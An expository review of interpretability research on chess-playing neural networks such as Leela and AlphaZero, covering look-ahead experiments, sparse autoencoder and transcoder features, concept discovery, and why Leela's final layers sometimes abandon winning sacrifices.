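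Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and assigns a high probability to one continuation after each. The two lines also had to use different squares, and the best one could not end in mate. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met all the conditions. Patching the landing square of either line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The attention head L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

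This is fairly good evidence that Leela represents two continuations at once. It is less clear whether it compares their outcomes. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so anything that weakens one candidate will tend to strengthen the other, even if the network scores each independently. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line, and the published breakdown by puzzle type uses 36 to 111 puzzles per type.

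In the interview with Filan, Jenner described an unpublished test that comes closer to a comparison. The team set up a few puzzles with two ways to start a mating attack. Disrupting either one left Leela's estimate of its winning chances high, but disrupting both lowered the estimate by more than the two separate effects combined. An estimate that depends on the best available line should behave this way. The team never extended the test to a large set of puzzles, so the result is only suggestive.

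### Calculation or familiar patterns

A commenter, p.b., proposed another explanation under Jenner's 2024 post, also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Leela may have learned patterns that extend over several moves. In training, it would often have seen that a knight move to g6 is good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the column in front of the king. It could then recommend the move because the position fits the pattern, without looking ahead to the capture and the mate.

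All three results are compatible with some version of pattern recognition, because the pattern itself includes a future move. To check that the pattern applies, the network has to compute whether a rook can reach h4 and attack the king from there. It might well store the answer on h4 and pass it to g6. Patching h4 would then stop the pattern from matching, and a probe could read the rook's move from the network even if the network had never worked through the line.

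These results rule out simpler explanations. A fixed score for checks near an exposed king would not depend so strongly on the square where a different piece will land two moves later. The pattern would also have to be detailed enough for Leela to detect a change on h6 that the small network misses. The 22,500 puzzles contain many different tactics, yet one probe can identify the third move in nearly all of them. If Leela relies on a library of patterns, those patterns share a way of representing the third move.

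The heads that follow piece movements are further evidence for shared parts. A network could combine a general procedure for working out what a rook on h4 would attack with a learned sense of which sacrifices are worth considering. Human players do something similar when a familiar pattern suggests a move and they confirm it by calculation. The experiments do not show how much Leela relies on each, and Cruz concedes that they cannot determine whether it is planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

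One way to separate the two is to test networks in unfamiliar positions. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a different transformer to copy Stockfish's moves. They excluded from its training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one kind than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network chose Stockfish's move in 67.7% of puzzles with these unseen combinations of pieces, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, so its tactical knowledge evidently does not depend on having seen the whole set of pieces before. But most tactics involve only a few pieces, so a puzzle with a third queen may still contain a familiar pattern.

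The same network adapted less well to larger changes. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, it finished third of six in ordinary chess, fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting position, and last in Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. These results suggest that the network can recombine what it has learned but has no general method for working out a good move. The results apply to Leela only by analogy, since this network plays at about the level of an average Lichess user.

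Cruz tried to create an unfamiliar test for Leela, using positions where two different first moves both forced mate and fitted the pattern of an immediate capture. No puzzle in the Lichess collection met these conditions, so Cruz constructed some by hand. Even in fairly simple positions, Leela sometimes chose neither mating move. This could be a failure to generalise, but it could also be because Leela, like AlphaZero, has little incentive to win quickly. In one position, Leela began to prefer the mating moves after Cruz made its favoured rook moves less attractive.

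Maia-3, which like Maia-2 imitates human players at a chosen rating, provides some indirect evidence for pattern recognition. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of Maia-3's 128 attention heads in turn and averaged the depth of the heads that affected a given move. This average depth increased as the rating rose from 700 to 2,500. If stronger play came mainly from following lines further, the increase should arguably be larger for longer mates. Relative to the best other move in the same position, the increase was 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, and these values are too close to distinguish.

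Smothered mates, a pattern that every strong player knows, showed the largest increase in depth with rating of the 13 standard puzzle themes, at 0.30 layers, while sacrifices showed almost none. This is at most weak evidence against look-ahead in Leela, because Maia-3 learns to predict human moves rather than to win, and a pattern detector might also need many layers. Litman also measured how depth changes with rating, not how many moves the network considers.

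### What the choice of puzzles hides

The filtering makes it hard to tell how often Leela looks ahead. Only 2.5% of the original puzzles remained, and puzzles are already unusual positions. According to Jenner's post, the effects were noisier and often small before the team removed the puzzles that the small network could solve. Even afterwards, some puzzles showed no effect. In the interview with Filan, Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place but that heuristics often determine the move without it.

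The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solves because, when Leela fails, it may be evaluating any of many wrong lines, and they would not know which later move to look for. This leaves open what happens when look-ahead and the final choice diverge, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong in its final output.

These choices do not explain the difference between squares. Selecting changes that ruin the right move guarantees that patching will have an effect somewhere, but not that the effect will appear on the landing square of the third move. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that Leela looks ahead than that look-ahead accounts for most of its strength.

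Sacrifices are a more serious limitation. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has offered a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues analysed puzzles with and without this overlap separately, and found that nearly all the effects were much stronger in puzzles with it. In the other puzzles, zeroing L12H12's weight linking the third move to the first had less effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The head may be doing something else in those positions, so the explanation that it carries information from the third move to the first applies mainly to sacrifices.

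Patching the square of the opponent's reply also has surprisingly little effect when no other move in the line lands there. In the example, the rook can give mate only because the pawn leaves h7 to make the capture, so calculating the line requires including that reply. Cruz found that probes could locate the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching gave no clear evidence that the network uses them directly. The fourth move, made by the opponent, was harder to decode than the fifth, made by the player.

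This fits the pattern explanation, in which the reply is part of a familiar sequence and needs no separate calculation. Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons that are less damaging to the case for look-ahead. First, the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, because they selected puzzles with obvious replies. Second, if the network no longer represents the opponent's best reply, it may not rate the first move any lower, since a weaker reply would only help the player. Puzzles with two plausible replies that call for different follow-ups would be more informative, but the filtering removed most of them.

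### Why a future move is not yet a subgoal

The player's next move passes the first two tests in the selected puzzles. The probe can decode the move from the activations, and the interventions show that the policy head's output depends on information stored on the move's landing square. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of the same mechanism in a newer Leela network, in what appears to be the same knight sacrifice. But the tests concern concepts such as material, mobility and threats, and a move is not one of these. Knowing that the rook will go to h4 does not show what advantage the network associates with that move.

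The altered positions provide part of the evidence the third test requires. Leela favours the knight sacrifice when the mate works but gives it less than 10% probability when a small change spoils the mate, so how it treats the loss of a knight depends on what follows. However, the researchers selected changes that had this effect, so the pairs cannot show how reliably Leela distinguishes sound sacrifices from unsound ones. They also do not show whether the network stops counting the knight's loss once it has detected the mate, or still counts the loss but gives the mate more weight. The same uncertainty applies to the queen sacrifice.

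Leela partly meets the fourth test. Its choice of a present move depends on information about a later one, as it must if it chooses the present move as a step towards the later one. But we don't know whether it chooses the present move because of what the later one achieves. Jenner explained to Filan that two procedures would fit the results. Leela could start with the aim of giving a particular checkmate and look for a move that prepares it, or it could start without an aim, consider possible first moves, and judge each by its best follow-up.

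Even that aim would not be an instrumental subgoal in the clearest cases, where the network gives up a knight to reach checkmate, because checkmate is the final goal. The best candidates for a subgoal are in the lines that end without mate, where the third or fifth move typically wins a piece. In those lines, L12H12, the head with the strongest evidence, matters less and L12H17 matters more. Cruz found that L12H17 carries information from the third move back to the first, but did not test whether that information includes the value of the piece to be won.

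A direct test could use pairs of positions in which the same third move captures a rook. Capturing it would win the game in one position, but in the other the opponent could still force a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks. An experimenter could then patch the activations on the rook's square from the second position into the first. If Leela favors the first move only because capturing the rook helps to win, that move should lose most of its probability, even though the capture is still available. If the rook has a cached value, the patch should make little difference. The patch would also have to leave Leela's prediction of the capture intact, which the probe for the third move could check.

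## Features found without human labels

The proposed test with the capturable rook, like nearly every experiment so far, starts from a concept that people already use. If Leela pursues intermediate states, chess players may have no word for them, and a probe for material would then find at most something correlated with them. This is a practical concern, since Lomasov and colleagues found that human concepts become harder to read in the deeper layers of a strong network. Several groups have therefore first split a network's activations into recurring parts without using labels, and then looked at what each part responds to.

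### Splitting activations into features

The individual numbers in the activations are hard to interpret. The usual explanation is that a network represents many more properties than it has numbers, so each number contributes to several unrelated properties. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations by way of a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, gives the simplest version as

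f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

where h is the list of activations, f is the strength of each feature and ĥ is the copy. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second adds up the feature strengths, so every active feature increases the total. If pinned knights affect the activations in a consistent way, the lowest total may come from using a single feature that is active for pinned knights and off otherwise, even though nobody has defined a pin. Researchers then look through the positions where a feature is most active and describe what they have in common.

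An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not the step that produced them. A transcoder has the same structure, but it predicts the output of one of the network's components from that component's input, so its features correspond to parts of the computation. If a feature is active when a knight is pinned, the component does something particular in those positions.

McGrath and colleagues had already applied a simpler method, non-negative matrix factorisation, to AlphaZero. It approximates the activations as a sum of a few factors that can add but never cancel out. People could interpret several of the factors. But like a probe, this method doesn't show whether the network uses these factors.

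Lin and colleagues looked for features and also ran interventions in a 15-layer Leela transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. In each layer, they trained a transcoder on the component that processes each square separately. They also trained a similar sparse model of the attention heads, whose features show which squares information came from. Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, for a total of about 490,000, and each square can activate only 30 of each kind per layer. These models reproduce more than 60% of the variance in each component's output.

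### What the features respond to

Lin and colleagues wrote an exact rule for each of 21 features and checked it against the squares where the feature was active. Precision is the share of those squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of all rule-fitting squares that activated the feature. Layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| The feature is active on | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
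| Opposing knights | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares that an opposing rook defends along its row | 0 | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Opposing pieces that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Squares where the player's queen or rook can give check | 13 | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Every square, when the value estimate is above 0.8 | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |

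Low recall often means the network divides a concept among several narrower features. The mate-threat feature covers only a tenth of the squares that fit its rule, so ablating it would leave most mate threats in place. Labels can also be more specific than the evidence supports. Lin and colleagues call the layer 13 feature a "checkmate target", but their rule tests only for check.

Three chess players rated features and the network's neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their active squares were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and neurons 2.05, so the features are much better units of analysis than neurons. But the published list contains only 21 of the 490,000 features, and the selection is probably favourable.

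*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer sample. The researchers trained a transcoder with 8,192 features on two middle layers of Maia-3, the network that imitates human players, and published notes on the first 20 features of each layer. Since the order of the features is arbitrary, this is close to a random selection. One feature marks an enemy king in danger of mate on its back row, another marks an enemy knight that a bishop has pinned, and a third marks a square from which a pawn could attack an enemy bishop. The researchers could not interpret at least six of the 40.

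Almost all the interpretable features describe a piece or a square and its relation to nearby pieces. Some concern possible moves, such as a square from which a knight could give check. None represents anything as general as winning material. This is limited evidence about networks trained to win, because Maia-3 is trained to predict human moves, and general aims might form in layers that the transcoder did not cover.

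### A mate in one that Leela underrates

In the position that Lin and colleagues analyse most closely, White can give checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7). Black's king stands in the corner beside that pawn. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen on h7, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending the pawn. Yet Leela assigns the mate a probability of 28.8%. It assigns a higher probability, 35.8%, to taking the knight with a pawn, and 26.1% to a queen capture on d7. Such failures are rare, since the same network solves 99.6% of Lichess mate-in-one puzzles.

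The researchers ranked the features by their effect on each move's probability, then intervened on some of the most important.

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut three links that carry the bishop's control from d3 to h7 | 23.4% |
| Subtract twice the contribution of the features behind those links | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature "defended by an opposing rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
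| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the pawn on g2 off the board | 91.7% |

Cutting the bishop's three links has little effect, probably because other features carry much the same information. The three features are near-duplicates in different layers. Subtracting twice their contribution almost eliminates the mate, but this does more than remove the bishop's support.

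The rook's feature is normally active on g7, where the rook defends the knight, and inactive on h7. After the researchers copied it to h7, later features changed largely as expected if the rook defended h7. A feature for queen checks supported along a diagonal dropped to zero, and the "checkmate target" feature fell by 31.5%. Leela therefore does not give a fixed bonus to every queen check beside the king.

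This is good evidence that Leela uses its representation of the defence, as the second test requires. It is also relevant to the third test, because Leela gives the check less weight when it appears not to work. However, 9.3% is still high for a move that would lose the queen to a rook, so the network may not have fully computed the consequences. Copying an unrelated feature to h7 would show how much of the fall is specific to the defence.

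The result for the g2 pawn is more surprising, because the pawn plays no part in the mate. It protects White's queen on h3. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn makes White's position look secure, which biases Leela towards cautious moves. They call this "defensive fixation".

Removing the pawn's feature changed the scores that the policy head turns into probabilities. The mate's score rose from 2.04 to 3.53, while the pawn capture's fell from 2.26 to −0.79 and the queen capture's from 1.95 to −2.24. The two falls alone would have raised the mate's probability to about 72%. They may be reasonable, since a slower move is riskier when the queen has no protection. The rise in the mate's score is harder to justify, because checkmate ends the game whether or not the queen was protected.

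The researchers also tested two of the steps by which the pawn might have this effect, and neither explains much of it. One involves a feature for queen exchanges that tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Steering against it raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points. The other involves a feature for checks threatened by an opposing rook or queen. Copying its activation from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. The pawn's influence is well established, but the term "defensive fixation" describes the behaviour more than it explains the mechanism.

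If Leela protected its queen only as a means of winning, the protection should stop mattering once mate is available. In this position it still matters a great deal, as it would if Leela were using a heuristic. However, Leela may not have fully detected the mate. The features show that it represented a queen check on h7, but not that it had computed that the king could not escape.

### Rival moves share few features

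Lin and colleagues tested whether Leela considers candidate moves separately. In many positions, they took its two most probable moves and listed the 100 features that most influenced each. They measured the overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An overlap of 7% means the two lists share about 13 features.

| Positions | Average overlap |
|---|---|
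| All | 7.05% |
| Leela strongly prefers one move | 1.63% |
| The two moves are nearly level | 8.39% |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% |

The features behind a move also affect each other much more than they affect the features behind its rival. In positions where Leela strongly preferred one move, removing an earlier feature changed later features behind the same move by an average of 67.1%, but changed those behind the rival move by only 1.8%.

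Leela might still judge both moves by whether they win material, even though they share only 13 features. One might expect such a general aim to produce more overlap, but it might need only one feature. The overlap is also about 40 times what chance would produce, so it would be worth finding out what the shared features are.

The measure could also miss a general aim. Lin and colleagues identify an active feature partly by its square. If the overlap is also calculated that way, captures on d7 and g7 would count as having nothing in common even if the same capture feature drives both. A feature that raised every move's score equally would not be listed either, because it would leave the probabilities unchanged. The policy head also contributes to the separation. It reads only a move's starting and landing squares, so information about different moves has to end up in different places, whatever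 the reason for considering them.

A better comparison would be across positions, regardless of the squares involved. If the same few features favoured winning a knight on one side of the board in one game and a rook on the other side in another, they might represent a general aim.

### Concepts taken from AlphaZero's plans

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, come closest to looking for subgoals directly. They assume that a plan serves one or more "instrumental goals", such as capturing a particular piece or controlling more of the board, and that plans in similar positions share such goals, so they define a concept over a sequence of positions instead of a single one.

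AlphaZero's search supplies the sequences. For each starting position, the researchers take the line that the search prefers and a worse line that it also examined. They then look for a direction v in the network's activations that satisfies

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t up to T

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t steps of the preferred line and the worse line. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept is piece activity, for example, AlphaZero's pieces should be at least as active at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the worse one. For plans that aim to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps v simple by setting most of its entries to zero. The researchers also add worse lines that branch off later in the plan, which narrows the possible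 directions for v.

A direction can meet these conditions without representing an aim. The search selects a line because it leads to better positions, so a direction that only tracks the chance of winning would tend to rise along that line. This is more likely because the researchers discard pairs of lines that the search rates about equally. Even a direction that represents something more specific, such as piece activity, might reflect a side effect of good play.

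Two filters remove many of the less useful directions. The first tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers selected positions that illustrate the concept, trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of them, and kept the concept if this student then agreed with the full network more often on the remaining positions. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. This filter would probably remove a simple measure of winning chances, since human games contain it too.

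Schut and colleagues then gave positions illustrating the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first tried to find AlphaZero's move themselves, then studied its preferred lines, and finally tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 positions before studying the lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. One grandmaster found none of 12 before and five afterwards. Scores improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

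The improvement suggests that the positions share something learnable, but no comparison group studied other AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for less natural moves, though they think players this strong would be less susceptible to that.

One puzzle illustrates what an instrumental subgoal in chess might look like. AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, then retreats it to e3 when a pawn attacks it from h6. The bishop could have gone directly to e3, as the grandmaster chose to do. The detour gets Black to advance the pawn, which weakens the protection of Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is better after this sacrifice because the pawn is on h6, and would be lost if it had not advanced.

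Here White creates a weakness for what it makes possible later, as the fourth test requires. But the line comes from AlphaZero's search, so it does not show that the network represents the weakness as something to create. Schut and colleagues also find it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, though they suggest that the concept involves exploiting weaknesses and improving piece placement.

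Poupart tried to use sparse autoencoders for this comparison of plans in Leela. His autoencoder receives the activations for the starting position and for a later position from either the preferred line or a worse one. Training encourages one group of features to stay the same for both lines and a second group to be active for only one, so the second group should contain whatever distinguishes the plans. Poupart identified features that seem to represent protection and rook threats. However, a classifier that used the second group to identify the better plans achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of only 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the first group. The features therefore do little to explain why one plan is better than another.

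### Whether any feature represents an aim

These studies mostly find features that represent threats, defences and possible captures on particular squares. In Lin and colleagues' case study, one such feature clearly affects the choice of move. None of the studies reports a feature that represents an aim, such as winning material, across many positions.

The value features in Leela's last layer are general, since they are active on every square when the player is winning or losing. But they represent the expected result, which is the final goal rather than a step towards it. Several of the tactical features concern mate, so they are also closely tied to the final goal.

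Another position from Lin and colleagues is closer to a step taken for a purpose. The opponent's queen and rook threaten mate on h7, and Leela defends with a knight. One feature marks h7 as a square the knight can defend, and another carries information from h7 to the knight's destination square. This resembles the attention-head evidence for look-ahead, except that the move is defensive. However, because the threat is mate, the example cannot show whether Leela would respond to a threat to a bishop only when losing the bishop matters.

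Failing to find a feature for winning material is only weak evidence that Leela has no such aim, because these methods could easily miss one. Researchers usually interpret a feature by looking at what the squares where it is most active have in common on the current board. Two positions in which a player is trying to win material may look different, and the similarity may appear only several moves later. A feature for that aim might therefore be among those that nobody could interpret. It might also be split into narrower features, as mate threats are, or lie in the part of the computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce.

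Leela may also use a fixed heuristic, such as always giving captures the same extra weight. The connections between the capture features and the policy head could store this preference without any activation representing it, so neither an autoencoder nor a transcoder would list it as a feature. An instrumental subgoal, by contrast, has to gain and lose weight from one position to the next, so some activation has to change with it, although the change may be spread over many features.

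Researchers could look for that change by interpreting features from the moves that follow as well as the current board. They could use Leela's principal variation to find positions that lead to a gain of material three or five moves later. Among positions with the same captures available now, a candidate feature should be more active in those that lead to the gain, regardless of which piece is captured or where. Removing the feature should make the preparatory moves less likely. As with the capturable rook, the decisive test would use positions where the same gain no longer helps. A feature that represents an instrumental subgoal should be less active there, while one that only predicts the gain should stay active.

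## When caution overrides a win the network has found

A fair test of whether a network keeps its queen out of habit needs evidence that the network found the win before choosing another move. Lin and colleagues analysed a mate in one that Leela underrated, but that case lacked such evidence. Sandmann and colleagues looked for it in the 15-layer Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had used to study look-ahead. They read out a move choice at every layer and searched for puzzles in which the right move ranks first at some layer but not in the final output.

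### Reading a move out of each layer

Every layer adjusts the activations it receives instead of replacing them, so activations in the middle of the network are roughly in a form the policy head can read. To read out layer 8, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero, keep the rescaling steps that normally follow each layer, and pass the result to the ordinary policy head. This gives a probability for every legal move, as if the network had stopped after layer 8. The method, called the logit lens, comes from research on language models. It involves no training, which matters because a decoder trained to reproduce the final output would tend to hide the disagreements the researchers wanted to find.

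To test whether the readings were good enough to be meaningful, the researchers had the layers play a tournament against each other. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,356 at layer 12, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. The late layers add most of the playing strength. The early readings are crude, and their ranking of the legal moves correlates negatively with the final ranking.

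### Forgotten puzzles

A forgotten puzzle is one in which the right first move has the highest probability at some intermediate layer but not at the last. Sandmann and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles and applied filters like those in the look-ahead experiments. A much weaker network had to give the right move a probability below 5% and the opponent's reply more than 70%. Leela also had to give more than 50% to each of the player's later moves, so it can finish the combination once the first move is played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles. For comparison, they used similar filters to select 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

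In three of the forgotten puzzles, the probability of the winning move changes as follows.

| Winning move | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output | Leela's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 with check, forcing mate | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | Queen retreats to c8 (37.0%) |
| Rook sacrifice on g7, winning the queen | 80.7% | 50.8% | 31.6% | King steps to f1 (53.0%) |
| Queen sacrifice on c8, leading to mate on the back row | 61.5% | 54.1% | 28.7% | Queen takes on a7 (63.7%) |

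The third example closely resembles the smothered mate. White can mate by giving up the queen, but Leela keeps the queen and captures something on the other side of the board.

In 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, meaning that the player's material falls below its starting level at some point. The first move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice in 98.3% of these puzzles, and Leela replaces it with a quiet move in 68.3%. The share of sacrifices is less informative than it looks, because filters of this kind select for sacrifices even among puzzles that Leela solves.

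Leela's choices in the table look cautious, but Stockfish, searching 20 moves deep, rates all three as losing. Before each move, the value head had also put the chance of a loss at 72% to 96%. A player who values safety only as a way to avoid losing has no reason to prefer a quiet move when the position is lost without the sacrifice. If Leela had really found the win, this is some of the best evidence that its caution is a habit.

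Whether the network has found the win is harder to establish than the definition of a forgotten puzzle suggests, because a move can rank first without any calculation. In the f1 puzzle, the winning capture already had 45.7% after layer 0, but the queen's three other captures had another 52% between them, so this layer mostly favoured captures by the queen. To count as forgotten, a puzzle's solution needs to lead at only one of the intermediate readings. By layer 13, the solution still leads in only about 44% of forgotten puzzles. The solution's median probability is 26% at that layer and 16% in the output, a much smaller drop than in the table. In one puzzle, a pawn move beats the winning queen sacrifice by 36.1% to 36.0%.

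### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Better evidence comes from repeating the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the landing square of the player's next move again had an unusually large effect on the odds of the right first move. In 85.9% of the puzzles tested, this effect exceeded the 95th percentile of the effects of patching random squares. A probe identified the next move in up to 79% of cases on the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% on the solved ones, although probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles.

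Attention head L12H12 still carries information from the next move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting this one link in the f1 puzzle lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. So in this puzzle the information reaches the output and favors the winning move, but something else outweighs it.

It is less clear how often the solution depends on this information. The researchers tested 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the solution still led at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the solution from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut the head's other 4,095 links instead. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds, since the information may travel by other routes. Even so, in many puzzles Leela may have favoured the sacrifice for its appearance and then stopped favouring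 it.

### What the value head detects, and when

Leela's value head gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the right move more highly. The researchers get this estimate by playing the move on the board and running the network again, so the two outputs that appear to disagree come from separate runs. Their later analysis shows the value head's estimate before any move is played.

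| | Win | Draw | Loss | Win, after the solution move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved puzzles | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

Given the same position, then, both heads miss the win. Sandmann and colleagues explain the value head's estimate by comparing it with an average over the moves that the policy head would play:

V̂(s) = Σ_m π(m | s) · V(s → m)

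Here π(m | s) is the probability of move m in position s, and V(s → m) is the value estimate after that move. For the forgotten puzzles, this gives an average win probability of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the solution, which has an average probability of 16.9% and leads to positions with a win probability of about 76%. The two heads are therefore consistent, in that the value head's estimate is about what it should be if Leela chose its move without searching.

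However, the value head was trained on games that Leela played with search, and the kind of search used in training nearly always solves these puzzles. An accurate forecast of such games would presumably be much closer to 75.6%. The value head therefore also errs, in the same direction as the policy head, and its output is not independent evidence that the network has found the win before the move is played.

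Mismatches between the two heads also occur in much simpler games. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and two sizes of tic-tac-toe, for which the correct values are known, and found that the policy head's moves diverged from those implied by the value head. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), which includes the same line of work, adds that the value head generalised poorly to positions rarely seen in training. Forgotten puzzles are probably positions of that kind.

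### Measuring what a layer favours

To find out whether caution explains the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues measured how far each layer's choices promote a given concept. They used Stockfish 8's scores, the same ones that the probes for AlphaZero had targeted. For a legal move m that leads from position s to s′, the change in concept c is

Δc_m = c(s′) − c(s)

and the concept preference of layer ℓ is the average change, weighted by that layer's move probabilities:

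Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

Suppose a position has only three legal moves, and c measures the safety of the player's own king in hundredths of a pawn. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Move | Change in king safety | Probability at a middle layer | Probability in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice | −20 | 70% | 10% |
| Queen retreat | +30 | 10% | 70% |
| Pawn capture | 0 | 20% | 20% |

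The middle layer's preference is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.1 × 30 = −11, and the output's is 0.1 × (−20) + 0.7 × 30 = +19. The later layers have moved probability towards moves that protect the king.

The researchers averaged this measure over 10,000 positions from games between chess engines. Early and middle layers favoured moves that exposed the opponent's king or created threats. From about layer 11 onwards, this preference weakened, while the preference for protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grew.

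On its own, this shift is weak evidence of a habit. Playing strength roughly doubles on the tournament's rating scale over the same layers, and stronger players respond to more threats because threats usually need a response. A network that calculated the consequences of every move perfectly might show the same trend in ordinary games. The measure also covers only one move ahead, so a queen sacrifice that leads to mate on the next move can score badly on every safety concept when it is played.

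### Steering against caution

The steering experiment tests whether a preference for safety actually costs Leela puzzles. For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final output's preference for the concept. They averaged the answer over 10,000 positions from engine games and over all 64 squares, which left one direction of 768 numbers, **v**. They then added it to the activations **h** of every square:

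**h**′ = **h** + α · n · **v**

where **v** has length 1, n is the typical size of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α makes Leela favour the concept less. No puzzles went into the calculation of **v**. To choose α, the researchers used half of a separate set of 10,000 puzzles and measured the solve rate on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

The largest improvement came at layer 13, where making Leela less inclined to reduce the opponent's threats raised the solve rate from 88.6% to 92.4%. With α fixed at −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the 8,595 forgotten puzzles outside the 10,000 used to choose α.

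Steering in random directions did much less. When the procedure could choose freely among all of Stockfish's concepts, it picked one related to safety or attack in all 200 splits, and in 180 of them it picked the opponent's threats at layer 13. Steering against the player's own king safety helped less. It worked only in the last layers and reached 90.9%.

These results satisfy the second test in a broad sense, because changing a direction tied to threats changes the moves. But the procedure finds whatever change in activations makes the output favour moves with a certain effect on Stockfish's score, so the results do not locate a representation of threats. At a strength of 0.5, the added vector is also half as long as a typical activation. This is a large disturbance, though Leela can evidently still play.

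Part of the effect, but probably not all of it, comes from steering making Leela take more pieces and give more checks, which is a good policy in puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues tested this simpler explanation by measuring how well each concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. However, three of the four safety and attack concepts steered better than this relationship predicted, and the concept for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most.

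The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which the right move had never ranked first at any layer, which complicates the claim that steering uncovers wins Leela had already found. Some of these solutions may have been present in a weaker form. But a general push towards aggressive moves would also solve them, even if the network had calculated nothing.

Steering an early layer gives clearer evidence of an override. Pushing Leela at layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the probabilities at most later layers hardly changed, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. The early push apparently did more to weaken the final layer's suppression of the solution than to strengthen the solution before that layer.

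### What training would have asked for

The caution could have come directly from the training objective. The policy head is trained to match the search's visit counts, so if the search also undervalued these sacrifices, training would have rewarded the final layer for undervaluing them. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate Leela's training data.

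On forgotten puzzles, the resulting target gave the right move an average probability of 93.1% and ranked it first in 99.4% of cases. Layer 13 was closer to this target than the output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. So on forgotten puzzles, the last layer usually moves Leela away from the answer its own objective would have rewarded.

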